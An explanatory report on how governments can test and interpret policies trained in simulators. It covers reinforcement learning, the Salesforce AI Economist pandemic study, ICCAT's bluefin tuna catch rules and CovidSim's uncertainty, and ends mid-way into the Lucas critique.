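# Testing and explaining policies learned in simulation before governments use them

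## Policies learned in simulation and the terms used to judge them

In this report, a policy is a rule that turns what officials observe into what they do. Examples are a formula that sets a catch limit from fish surveys and a schedule that sets how much water to release from a reservoir at each water level. A simulation-trained policy is one that a computer finds by repeated trial in a model, or simulator, which is a program that imitates the part of the world the rule acts on, including how people respond to the rule. The computer tries a rule, scores the result, alters the rule and tries again, sometimes millions of times. Water engineers have used this method for about two decades. More recently, researchers have tried it on lockdowns, taxes and fishing quotas, and governments have to work out how to judge rules that no official wrote.

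No health department can impose ten thousand different lockdowns to see which works best, but it can try them in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. It could instead learn from past records alone, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as offline learning, but the records may hold few examples of the situations and actions that matter. For example, a city that has never imposed a strict lockdown at a low case count has no data on what such a lockdown does. A simulator will still produce an answer for that case, but the answer depends on the assumptions someone built into it.

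### The training loop

Suppose a city sets a restriction level every Monday, from 0 (no restrictions) to 3 (stay at home), based only on the previous week's new cases per 100,000 residents. The example below uses invented numbers to show one turn of the training loop.

The simulator gives the policy an observation, here 120 cases, and the policy chooses an action, here restriction level 1. The simulator then runs the week. Its artificial residents meet, infect one another and recover, some ignore the rules, and the week ends with 105 cases. A formula converts that outcome into a score. In this city, the score is minus the number of cases, minus 20 points per restriction level for lost trade and schooling, so the week scores −105 − 20 = −125. The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy, and the next week begins from 105 cases. The objective is the number that training maximises,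 usually the sum of the weekly scores over a simulated epidemic.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making that adjustment from a stream of actions and scores. The simplest version keeps a table, with a row for each band of case counts and a column for each restriction level. Each cell holds an estimate of the total score that will follow from choosing that level at that count and choosing well afterwards, and every simulated week corrects one cell a little. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) gives the standard equation that the best possible estimates satisfy:

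Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s is the situation (120 cases), a is the action (level 1) and R is this week's score. V(s′) is the best total obtainable from next week's situation, E averages over the simulator's chance events, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later weeks count for less. The finished policy chooses the level with the highest Q. The last term matters in an epidemic because fewer infections now mean fewer for months, so level 2 may score worse than level 1 this week and still have the higher Q. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network (a large formula with many adjustable numbers) replaces it.

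Direct policy search instead fixes the form of a rule and tunes the numbers in it. The city might choose the form "level 1 above A cases, level 2 above B, level 3 above C". The computer draws many sets of values for A, B and C, tests each in complete simulated epidemics, combines the best sets, drops the worst and repeats. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) describes this cycle for dams. If the city keeps illness and economic loss as separate objectives, the search returns a collection of rules that trade one off against the other, and the choice among them depends on the decision-maker's preferences.

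The two methods overlap, since some reinforcement learning algorithms also adjust a rule's parameters directly. Direct policy search can only return a rule of the form that someone chose beforehand, which matters to officials. The designer can choose a form as simple as three thresholds or as complex as a neural network.

### Errors in the simulator, the objective and the policy

The *Bi-Level* paper uses separate notation for the simulated world, the simulated reward and the policy. The distinction is also useful in ordinary language, because each can be wrong while the others are right. The table shows the city's choice at 120 cases, counting only one week.

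| Assumptions | Score of level 1 | Score of level 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator as built: 105 cases under level 1, 90 under level 2; 20 points per level | −125 | −130 | Level 1 |
| Level 1 really leads to 112 cases | −132 | −130 | Level 2 |
| Simulator as built, but 10 points per level | −115 | −110 | Level 2 |

In the second row, the simulator was wrong by seven cases, about 6 per cent, which was enough to change the answer. The third row uses the same simulator as the first and changes only the objective. Epidemiological data cannot settle whether the penalty for a restriction level should be 10 points or 20, because that depends on a judgement about how much illness a week of schooling is worth. The policy can also be flawed. The search may have stopped too early, three thresholds may be too crude, or the simulated epidemics may have reached 400 cases so rarely that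 the rule's response at that level is almost arbitrary.

Modellers reduce the simulator's errors by calibration, which means adjusting its parameters until its output matches past data. Calibration does not fix a badly chosen objective. A policy can also still overfit to the simulator, scoring well because of features that the world does not share. This happens because a search that keeps high-scoring policies will also keep those that benefit from the simulator's errors. The resulting difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the world is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

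Accuracy, which is easily confused with robustness, is how close the simulator's predictions come to actual events. A policy is robust to the extent that its results hold up when the assumptions change. A scenario is one complete set of assumptions, and a policy's regret in a scenario is how far its result falls short of the best available policy's result in that scenario. If the table's first two rows are two scenarios, always choosing level 1 has a regret of 0 in the first and 2 in the second, while always choosing level 2 has a regret of 5 in the first and 0 in the second.

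An accurate simulator does not guarantee a robust policy. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim2Act* that a simulator can look accurate on average and still be poor on rare, risky actions, for which it had little data. A policy compares the predicted rewards of different actions, so a small error on one of them can reverse the ranking. Their experiments concern supply chains, but a city whose records come mostly from levels 0 and 1 would have the same problem with level 3. A reversed ranking can do little harm, and in the table it loses two points. It becomes serious when the error on a seldom-tried action is large, or when the same wrong choice recurs every week. Conversely, a mediocre simulator can support a robust policy if the same level comes out best under every plausible assumption.

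### Why a good forecast does not vouch for a policy

If a forecaster predicts 105 cases for a week and 112 occur, the error is known by the following Monday. The claim that level 1 was a better choice than level 2 cannot be checked this way, because the city spent the week under only one level and nobody observed the number of cases under the other. A simulator with a good forecasting record can therefore still give misleading comparisons between levels, because that record covers only the levels officials chose.

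Outcomes alone can also mislead because they depend partly on luck. In *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, Srivastava and Bunge (2026) imagine two cities. One evacuates a district because its evidence suggests a serious flood, but the flood never comes. The other decides against evacuating, and an unexpected surge then causes severe damage. Judging either decision requires knowing what information the city had and which alternatives it weighed.

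*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes an expensive real reform that involved no algorithm. In 2014 the British Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results, without running a pilot. Reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to any one company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent. Gilbert has good reason to count the reform a failure, but a pilot with comparison areas might have shown how much of either change it caused, which those two figures alone cannot.

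A simulator can compare two levels of restrictions by running the same epidemic under each, with the same chance events in both runs. The comparison is only as good as the simulator's model of how people respond to restrictions, which is usually the part based on the least data.

Fisheries scientists have built this difference into their procedures. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets catch limits for those fish, uses both ordinary stock assessments and simulation tests of catch rules. ICCAT (2022) explains that most assessments are meant to forecast the most likely future, while the simulation tests deliberately cover a wide range of scenarios, including unlikely but important ones. Numbers from the assessments and the tests may not be comparable, even if they have similar names.

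### Readable policies and explained policies

A policy is interpretable if a person can read it and work out by hand what action it will take. An example is "level 1 above 50 cases, level 2 above 150, level 3 above 300." A journalist with Monday's case count can say what the city will do and which threshold applies. A large neural network trained for the same task is not interpretable, even if the city publishes every number in it.

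For a policy of that kind, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation after training, such as a chart of how the chosen level changes as cases rise. The chart can misrepresent the policy. Distillation trains a simple policy to imitate the complex one. People can read the actual rule in force if the city adopts the simple policy, but if the city keeps the complex one, the simple policy is just another explanation of it.

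Carruthers (2021) gives a real example in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, where CMP stands for candidate management procedure, the fisheries term for a proposed catch rule. His rule relies on two neural networks, each with 57 inputs and 2,017 parameters, that estimate the weight of tuna in the western and eastern Atlantic. Carruthers rejects the label "black box", arguing that anyone can plot the parameters and measure how the estimate responds to each input. The responses he measured were complicated. A rise in one index of abundance could raise or lower the eastern estimate, depending on the other data. A scientist can learn a good deal about the networks from his charts, but a fishing minister could not use them to work out next year's catch limit.

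### Advice, automatic action and decisions about one person

The policy is advisory if the city's program prints "level 2" and a health officer then decides what to do, but it acts by itself if the printout takes legal effect on Monday morning without anyone's approval. Most proposals for government are advisory. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), for instance, describes AI that forecasts needs and recommends changes to housing and health policy while policymakers and the public keep the final decision.

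Advice can turn into automatic action without anyone intending it. An officer who has accepted many recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully. Salesforce researchers trained pandemic policies in a simulator called the AI Economist. In an ethics review of that work, the company warned that simulation gives results "a veneer of precision and objectivity", and that people might use them directly, without outside validation.

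The management of Atlantic bluefin tuna falls somewhere between the two. The commission agreed on a catch rule in advance and has largely followed its output since 2022, according to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), but its scientists check every year for exceptional circumstances that the simulations did not cover. People now choose the rule and decide when to suspend it, instead of setting each year's limit themselves. The ICCAT page carries a notice that ChatGPT generated it, so its details deserve some caution.

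A weekly restriction level is also a general rule, the same for every resident, while a decision about whether a named person receives a benefit concerns one individual. An error in that decision falls on that individual, who may want reasons and an appeal, and such decisions often carry legal duties that general rules do not. The evidence also differs, because an agency that decides thousands of similar cases can compare their outcomes, whereas a city gets one epidemic at a time. Organ allocation belongs to both categories, since a general formula ranks everyone on a waiting list and determines which particular patient receives a liver.

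### How far learned policies had reached government by late 2026

Research covers hydropower, epidemics, economic policy and organ transplants. *Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, are widely used, and introduces a neural-network method. In *Neetyabhas*, Deshkar, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning for both the policymakers and the individual residents in a simulated outbreak, with no outside data for training or testing. Economists have trained tax schedules and interest-rate rules in simulated economies. Transplant authorities in the United States compare proposed allocation formulas in a simulator before changing the one in use.

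Simulators are common in government. Hindustan Times' *Feels like home* cites an estimate by the market research firm ABI Research that more than 500 cities have a digital twin, a simulation of the city fed with real data. Officials use these mainly to test plans that people drew up, such as a new footbridge in Singapore. *Before It Goes Public*, by Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes how the agency tests draft public messages on simulated citizens. Neither use involves a computer searching for the policy.

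An experiment in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) is closer to the training loop. A language model drafted a strategy against violent crime, simulated stakeholders evaluated it, and the model revised the provisions and submitted them again. RAND considers the drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

A government's announcement of a simulation tool is a poor guide to whether the tool is in use. Argentina's Ministry of Human Capital promised a "social digital twin" that would describe, explain and predict social conditions and suggest interventions, according to Ámbito's *El Ministerio de Capital Humano dio detalles de "Gemelo Digital Social"*. President Javier Milei publicised it in a video. Two months later, in August 2026, Celichini (2026) reported in *Gemelo Social Digital* that people in the ministry admitted "there is nothing".

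The tuna commission provides a better-documented test, because a machine-learned rule was a candidate in a real decision there. Carruthers used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train neural networks on 41,472 simulated futures for the fishery. The networks learned to estimate the quantity of fish, which is known exactly in the simulation, and a fixed harvest rate then turned the estimate into a catch limit. In simulation, the rule allowed higher catches than the conventional candidates when the stock was productive and left more fish in the sea when it was not.

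The "AI" candidate had dropped out by October 2022, according to ICCAT's *Report of the Fourth Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna* (2022), and officials narrowed the remaining four candidates to two. According to the meeting's agenda, several earlier candidates had lost their developers' support, so the episode is weak evidence on whether governments would refuse a neural network if someone pressed them to accept one.

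In November 2022 the commission adopted its first management procedure for bluefin, according to NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency. The chosen rule takes a weighted average of ten abundance indices, smooths it over three years and multiplies it by a fixed harvest rate, all of which can be done on a calculator. ICCAT reports that similar procedures came into force for northern albacore in 2017 and North Atlantic swordfish in 2024.

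Rules tested in simulation govern real catches, but there is little clear public evidence that any government follows a policy found by reinforcement learning. Some may follow one without saying so, since a dam operator or a traffic department has little reason to announce where its rule came from. It is also unclear which policies count as learned. The developers of the conventional tuna rules had tuned them against the same simulated oceans, and Carruthers asks why it should matter whether the network doing the fitting is in the developer's brain or in the computer. On a broad reading of "learned", the bluefin rule qualifies, because people chose its form and used a simulator to help choose its numbers.

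## One study from start to finish: pandemic policies from the AI Economist

A fishing minister would have struggled to interpret the neural networks in Carruthers's tuna rule. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, by contrast, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) at Salesforce Research and Harvard tried to train COVID-19 policies that people could read and that would still do well if the simulator was somewhat wrong. They used the AI Economist, Salesforce's framework for training a simulated government and those it governs at the same time.

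### The simulated country

The simulator has 51 governors, one for each state and Washington, D.C., and one federal government. Each governor chooses a stringency level from 1 to 10, a single number that stands for all restrictions, such as limits on indoor dining. The federal government chooses one of 20 levels of direct payment to residents, from nothing to about $55 per person per day. Real governments cannot change policy daily, so the team let a governor change level at most once in 28 days and the federal government act every 90 days.

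The epidemic follows a standard SIR model, which sorts each state's residents into susceptible, infected and recovered, and the team added a fourth group for the vaccinated. The number of new infections each day is β × S × I / n, where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people, n is the state's population and β is the transmission rate. One in fourteen infected people recovers each day, and the model counts 2 per cent of the "recovered" as dead. Restrictions enter through β:

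β = β⁰ + β^π × (stringency level 29 days earlier)

Each state has its own intercept β⁰ and slope β^π, and the slope is negative if restrictions reduce transmission. Suppose a state has an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of −0.01 (invented numbers). At restriction level 10, β is 0.07. An infection lasts 14 days on average, so each infected person infects 0.07 × 14 = 0.98 others while nearly everyone is susceptible, and the epidemic slowly shrinks. At level 5, each infects 1.68 others and the epidemic grows.

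In the simulation, unemployment depends on recent changes in stringency. When a governor tightens restrictions, unemployment jumps, and the effect then fades at a speed the team estimated from data. Oddly, this means that if a governor imposed the strictest level and never lifted it, the extra unemployment would eventually disappear.

The team fitted these equations to data through November 2020, used December to tune settings and kept January to April 2021 for testing. With the governors' actual restrictions as input, the simulator accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in unemployment and 39 per cent of the variance in deaths in the 2020 data. In the 2021 test data, the figures were 54 and 35 per cent. The small drop for deaths suggests that the fit was not specific to 2020, but most of the variation in deaths came from something the simulator lacks, even in the data used to fit it.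 The test was a little easier than a real forecast, because the team set the start date and pace of vaccination to roughly match what happened.

### An objective inferred from past decisions

Every governor and the federal government maximises a weighted sum that the paper calls social welfare:

F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

H is a health index that falls with each death, E is an economic index that rises with output, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on health. The team scaled both indices so that keeping restrictions at their minimum throughout gives H = 0 and E = 1, while keeping them at their maximum gives H = 1 and E = 0.

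The economic index penalises deep slumps more than mild ones. Before scaling, its daily value is 2 − 1/x, where x is output as a fraction of its level before the pandemic. A fall in output from 100 to 90 per cent lowers the value by 0.11, and a further fall to 80 per cent lowers it by another 0.14. Federal payments count as state output, so they raise a state's index most when its economy is weakest, which makes its governor more willing to impose restrictions. Because the payments affect governors' choices, the team had to train both levels of government together. At first the simulated federal government paid out almost random amounts, so that governors learned to respond to a wide range of subsidies before it began to optimise its own choices.

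The team inferred α from each state's real policy. They ran that policy and the two extremes through the simulator, drew a curve through the three results to represent the best attainable trade-offs, and picked the α that made the real policy the best point on the curve. This charitably assumes that each state ended up with the balance it wanted. Trott and colleagues say that any real use would have to start by stating priorities, not by inferring them afterwards.

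Subsidies depend heavily on the weight given to health relative to the economy. With the inferred weights, the learned federal policy paid out about $35 billion on average. Quadrupling that weight for the federal government, in the same simulator, raised payments to $4.4 trillion.

### The log-linear policy, with one probability worked by hand

The team wanted a policy that people could inspect, so they gave the governors a log-linear formula. It gives each stringency level a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and turns the scores into probabilities:

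P(level j) = exp(b_j + Σ_k o_k × W_kj) / Z

Here o_k is the k-th input, such as the share of residents infected, and W_kj is the weight that links this input to level j. The bias b_j is specific to the state and makes level j more or less likely regardless of the inputs. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and Z is the sum of these exponentials over all levels, so the probabilities add up to 1.

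A simplified version has three levels and two inputs, again with invented numbers. The first input is the percentage of residents who are infected, which is 2 here. The second is the percentage who are vaccinated divided by ten, so with 10 per cent vaccinated it is 1.

| Level | Infections | Vaccinations | Bias | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 × −0.5 = −1.0 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 | 20% |
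| Middle | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 30% |
| High | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × −0.4 = −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 50% |

Z is 0.67 + 1.00 + 1.65 = 3.32, so the probability of the high level is 1.65 / 3.32, or about 50 per cent. If vaccination rises to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, the same calculation gives a probability of 23 per cent for the high level and 46 per cent for the low level.

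The policy is called "log-linear" because the logarithm of the ratio between two levels' probabilities is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the example, one more percentage point of infections multiplies the odds of high against low by about 2.7, whether 10 or 60 per cent of residents are vaccinated. This makes the formula easy to reason about, but because the policy can only add the two effects together, it cannot learn to give infections less weight once most people are vaccinated.

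The real state policy has ten levels and about eleven inputs, which gives about 110 weights shared by all states, plus 510 biases. An analyst could work out its recommendation with a spreadsheet, but the result is a set of probabilities, so a governor would have to pick a level at random according to those probabilities or take the most likely one. The federal policy uses a similar formula, but its inputs include ten quantities for each of 51 states. With 20 payment levels, that comes to more than 10,000 weights, which is too many for the policy to be readable even though the formula is simple. The paper charts only the state policy's weights.

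### What the learned policies achieved in simulation

The team ran the learned policies from 22 March 2020 to 30 April 2021 and compared them with the real policies in the same simulator. The learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent, averaged over ten training runs, and improved welfare in 33 of the 51 states. The simulated governors set tighter restrictions than the real ones at the start, then relaxed them faster. Far fewer people died in the simulation under the learned policies, but average unemployment was higher.

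The 4.7 per cent is a percentage of an index, so it does not translate into lives or dollars. Part of the gain comes from lower spending, since the learned policy pays $35 billion in subsidies and the real policies paid $630 billion. In the model, federal payments can only lower the federal economic index, because the government has to borrow the money, and their only benefit at federal level is to make governors stricter. Congress presumably also wanted people who had lost their jobs to be able to pay their rent. The simulator cannot represent that aim because it treats all residents of a state alike, so its finding that most of the $630 billion was unnecessary is a weak argument against the payments.

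The comparison also gave the learned policies the benefit of hindsight. They acted from March 2020 in a simulator calibrated on data from all of 2020, while real governors had to decide in March without knowing how the epidemic would unfold. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the later data stands in for the scientific estimates and past experience that a government could draw on. That may be fair for a familiar disease, but COVID-19 was new, and much of the simulator's information about how transmission responds to restrictions did not exist in March 2020.

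The study also compared the learned policies only with past policy. A hand-written rule with three thresholds might have scored just as well in this simulator, so the study doesn't show that the gain required reinforcement learning.

### What reading the weights revealed

Most of the learned weights matched common sense. The policy tended towards stricter levels as the numbers of susceptible and infected people rose, and looser ones as more people recovered or were vaccinated.

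One weight looked less sensible. It shifted the policy strongly towards looser restrictions simply because time had passed. The paper's Methods section does not list elapsed time among the governors' inputs, but the chart of weights shows the dependence. The policy probably learned this because every simulated epidemic began on the same date and vaccines always arrived on 12 January 2021, so the day number was a good guide to the stage of the epidemic in the simulator. In a real epidemic with a late vaccine or a new variant, a policy like this could relax restrictions on schedule while infections were rising.

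Trott and colleagues say that a practitioner might reduce the policy's reliance on the time index, or remove the index, but they don't report retraining the policy without it. The example is still the study's best evidence for using readable policies, because the team could spot this dubious reliance from a chart before any test had revealed it, and the remedy is straightforward.

The sign of a single weight means little, though. Because the susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated shares in this simulator always add up to the whole population, someone could add 1 to all four weights for some level, subtract 1 from the bias, and get a policy that behaves identically. Only the differences between the four weights are informative. Deaths are always exactly 2 per cent of the recovered, so the weights on deaths and recoveries describe one input. The paper's main interpretation still holds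 because it depends on the contrast between groups, but an official who asked what the policy does "because of deaths" would get an arbitrary answer.

### The sensitivity grid

To see whether the gains depended on exact calibration, the team multiplied the restrictions' effect on transmission in the simulator by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and their effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Without retraining the learned policies, they then ran them and the real policies at each combination of the two factors and calculated federal welfare scores.

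In the invented state above, level 10 brought new infections per case down to 0.98. If restrictions are 15 per cent less effective, the slope becomes −0.0085 and the number rises to 1.19, so even the strictest level no longer stops the epidemic. Even so, the learned policies kept their advantage across most of the grid, but lost it where the team had strongly rescaled both responses.

This is evidence that the result does not depend on one lucky set of parameters, but two features of the test favor the learned policies. First, the learned policies could react to the different infections and unemployment they observed across the grid, while the real policies stayed fixed as a recorded sequence of levels. Actual governors would also have reacted if unemployment had been 50% higher. Second, the range for transmission is narrow for a simulator that explains little more than a third of the variance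 in deaths, and the paper does not derive that range from the size of the calibration errors.

The larger limit is that the grid changes the size of two responses but not the model's structure. Multiplying the unemployment effect by 1.5 makes the initial jump bigger, but the extra unemployment still fades under a lockdown that never ends. At every point on the grid there is one variant, nobody catches the disease twice, vaccines protect completely and infections never cross a state line. A given stringency level also has the same effect on transmission in the first month as in the tenth. Trott and colleagues note that a second lockdown may work less well than the first because people tire of restrictions, but say they lacked the data to model this. They also concede that the link between stringency and outcomes could be a spurious correlation. A policy that exploited any of these features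 would pass the test at every point on the grid.

### The missing neural network and the earlier tax study

The paper does not report how much performance is lost by using the simple formula. All its reported results come from log-linear policies, and the Methods section mentions no neural-network policy trained on the same simulator for comparison. If such a network improved on the real policies by 5 per cent, an official would lose almost nothing by using the readable formula, but if it improved on them by 15 per cent, the official would have to think harder about the choice.

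The team had the tools for the comparison. *WarpDrive* (2021), a Salesforce paper on fast training software, used the same COVID-19 simulator as a benchmark, and the software included a neural-network policy. The paper reports 24 times as many simulated steps per second during training as on a 16-processor machine, but it does not report welfare.

Salesforce's tax research, which began before the pandemic work, used policies that were harder to read. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used deep neural networks for both the government and the taxpayers. Four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses over ten tax years, and the government sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year. Workers skilled at building learned to specialise in it, and high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

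The main comparison was with a well-known theoretical formula for optimal taxation by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the learned taxes matched the formula, which helped check that the training method works. In a more complex economy with four workers, the learned taxes beat the formula by 8 per cent on a measure of total well-being that gives more weight to the poor, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

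The learned tax schedules were strange. With four workers, the highest rates fell on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest rates were just below and just above that range. Anyone can work out a tax bill from such a schedule, but Zheng and colleagues say the environment is too complex for an intuitive explanation of why these rates do best. Officials need more than a readable policy, because a finance minister would have to explain why the rates work in order to defend them.

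The two studies cannot be combined to estimate how much performance is lost by using a simpler policy, because they differ in subject, simulator and baseline as well as in the type of policy.

### The simulation card and what followed

Trott and colleagues call their pandemic work a proof of concept and say they "do not endorse using the AI policies learned in this simulation for actual policymaking". Salesforce commissioned an outside human rights assessment before release and left interactive controls out of the public demonstration. People who wanted the code had to give their name, affiliation and intended use, and agree to a code of conduct.

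Salesforce also published a "simulation card" with the pandemic simulator. The card gives the simulator's data sources, variable definitions, explicit and implicit assumptions, basic performance figures, and intended users and uses. Salesforce had introduced the format with the code for its tax simulations. According to its *The First Simulation Card for Ethical AI Simulations*, the idea follows the model cards and data sheets that developers already publish for trained models and datasets. The company argues that simulators need their own version because one simulator can generate many datasets, and a bias in its design may affect all of them.

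A card like this would help an official who asks what the simulator leaves out. But it relies on the developer's candour, and it cannot show how much a policy's score depends on a listed assumption. Salesforce was less careful elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their tax results were not meant for the real world, but in a post promoting the study, Salesforce asked whether humans or AI can design better tax policy and answered that "AI does it better". Salesforce added in the same post that AI should assist officials, not replace them, but a busy reader could easily remember only the first claim.

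Salesforce later stopped maintaining the project, and its code repository, *Foundation + AI Economist*, has been read-only since 6 November 2023. *Enabling High Data Throughput Reinforcement Learning on GPUs* (2024) used the pandemic simulator as a speed test, showing that training speed rises almost in proportion to the number of simulations run at once, up to about 1,000.

Other researchers have worked on the same problem. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues trained a neural-network agent on data from 186 countries and presented it at the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference. In their model, it did better than the average government response. They then tested it on simulated pandemics that were not in its training, a test that Trott and colleagues' grid did not include. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic* (2025) keeps several objectives separate, so that officials can see the trade-offs before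 choosing a weight such as α. Its results for measles suggest that a 5 per cent drop in vaccination coverage would require much stricter and costlier measures.

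## Checking the simulator before training a policy in it

The pandemic simulator built by Trott and colleagues accounted for 35 per cent of the variance in deaths over the four months of data they kept back for testing. A health department can't tell from that figure whether to train a policy in the simulator. The code might contain a mistake, and quite different parameter values might have fitted just as well. The fit also doesn't show how the simulator would respond to restrictions that no governor tried. It makes sense to check the code first, because calibrating a program that has a bug may only hide the bug.

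### Checking the code

Verification means checking that a program carries out the intended equations, usually by running cases with known answers. For example, if nobody in an epidemic simulator can transmit the disease, there should be no new infections, and the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people should add up to the whole population every day.

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) describes checks on two simulators of a national economy that were meant for training a language model. Ten cases were run on the simulators without the language model, including single shocks, combined shocks and tests of whether the economy drifts back to normal. In one case, the interest rate was raised and annualised inflation fell from 7.25 to 5.53 within a quarter. Textbooks predict a fall, so this case would expose an error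 that made inflation rise instead. It would not expose a response twice as large as the equations imply, unless someone had worked out the right size separately.

A reviewer should also be able to rerun the program and get the published numbers. CovidSim, Imperial College London's epidemic simulator, contributed to the British government's decision to try to suppress the virus in March 2020. Edeling and colleagues (2021) could reproduce its published results exactly with the original code on Microsoft's cloud service, but not on a Linux machine.

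Code can pass every such test and still implement a bad equation. In the AI Economist, unemployment fades during an endless lockdown because the programmers correctly implemented an equation that has that property.

### Testing the fit on new data

Validation compares the simulator's output with real-world data that was not used in calibration. A simulator with many adjustable parameters can match its calibration data for the wrong reasons, and its errors tend to appear when it is applied to a new period or place. The modellers should finalise the parameters before they look at the test data. They should also compare the simulator's accuracy with that of a crude forecast, such as "next week will be like this week", which can be surprisingly hard to beat.

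Even a very good result leaves most possible policies untested. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that fits a demand model to its past sales and uses it to choose each store's orders. If the retailer holds back half of its records for validation, it tests the model only on the kinds of orders the old policy placed, but it will consider other kinds when it searches for a better policy.

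### Two models with the same past and different advice

A parameter is identifiable if the data can distinguish its true value from other values. Suppose a city has always closed its schools and restaurants together. Each infected person infects 1.5 others when both are open and 0.9 when both are closed (all the numbers here are invented). Closing both cuts the number by 0.6, but nobody can tell from the city's records how much of this came from closing the schools. One modeller attributes 0.5 to closing the schools and 0.1 to closing the restaurants, and another does the reverse.

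| Situation | In the records? | New infections per case, "schools" model | New infections per case, "restaurants" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both closed | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only schools closed | No | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Only restaurants closed | No | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Both models fit the city's history perfectly, and both would pass validation on another year of the same kind of data. Suppose the city now wants a policy that closes only schools or only restaurants. A search using the "schools" model will choose to close the schools, and the model will predict a steady 100 infections in each round of transmission. If the "restaurants" model is correct, infections will instead rise from 100 to 538 after five rounds. More records of the same kind can't show which model is right, but a few weeks with only the schools closed might, as might data from a city that closed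 schools and restaurants separately.

In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) varied four uncertain features of the virus and the disease in a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but very different numbers of people who had been infected or were immune. The AI Economist's policy loosens restrictions as more people recover, so a policy like it could give different advice under each combination, and no one could tell from the death figures which advice was right.

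One response is to use a simpler model. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a complex epidemic model with a simple one. Three reasonable versions of the complex model differed more from one another than their average did from the simple model, and the paper concludes that policymakers gain little from the complexity. This is a fair point about forecasts but less convincing for choosing a policy. A model with a single parameter for "closures" would fit the city's history, but it would hide the ambiguity and couldn't estimate the effect of closing the schools alone.

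### How far CovidSim's predictions spread

When the data do not determine the parameters, modellers can at least vary them and see how much the predictions change. Edeling and colleagues did this for CovidSim, which has 940 input parameters. With advice from the Imperial team, they examined 60 in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that proved influential. They gave each one a plausible range, treated every value in the range as equally likely, and ran the simulator 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

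Both scenarios combined social distancing, school and university closures, isolation of cases and household quarantine. Distancing and closures started when weekly intensive care admissions passed one threshold and stopped when they fell below another. In the stricter scenario, these measures started at 60 admissions and stopped at 15, while in the looser one they started at 400 and stopped at 300.

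Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much distancing reduces contact, and the delay before cases isolate. The last two depend largely on how people behave.

The inputs varied by about 20 per cent around their averages (measured as a standard deviation). Predicted deaths varied by 61 per cent in the stricter scenario and 39 per cent in the looser one, so the simulator roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first case and doubled it in the second. In the stricter scenario, the standard settings predicted 9,500 deaths, while the average over all the runs was almost double that. In the looser scenario, the standard settings predicted 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible settings reached that number in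 under 200 days.

Even these wide ranges did not cover Britain's actual death count well in either scenario. Varying the parameters doesn't reveal errors in the model's structure, or in the fixed assumptions about when the epidemic began and how fast it spread at first. The method also depends on people choosing the right 60 parameters out of 940, and on parameter ranges that were partly guesses.

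None of this shows that the government was wrong to listen to the model. Edeling and colleagues point out that the Imperial team never claimed to forecast the coming months' deaths. The team mainly argued that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and such broad conclusions can hold despite an error of a factor of three. A learned policy relies on much finer comparisons, such as whether level 1 is slightly better than level 2 this week. Some errors affect both levels alike and cancel in the comparison, so a reviewer should ask how widely the difference between two policies varies. The main results of the CovidSim study give the spread in deaths for each scenario separately, not the spread in the difference between scenarios.

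### When people respond to the rule itself

Even rich data on past interventions can mislead, because people adapt to the rule used to choose those interventions. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and it became known as the Lucas critique.

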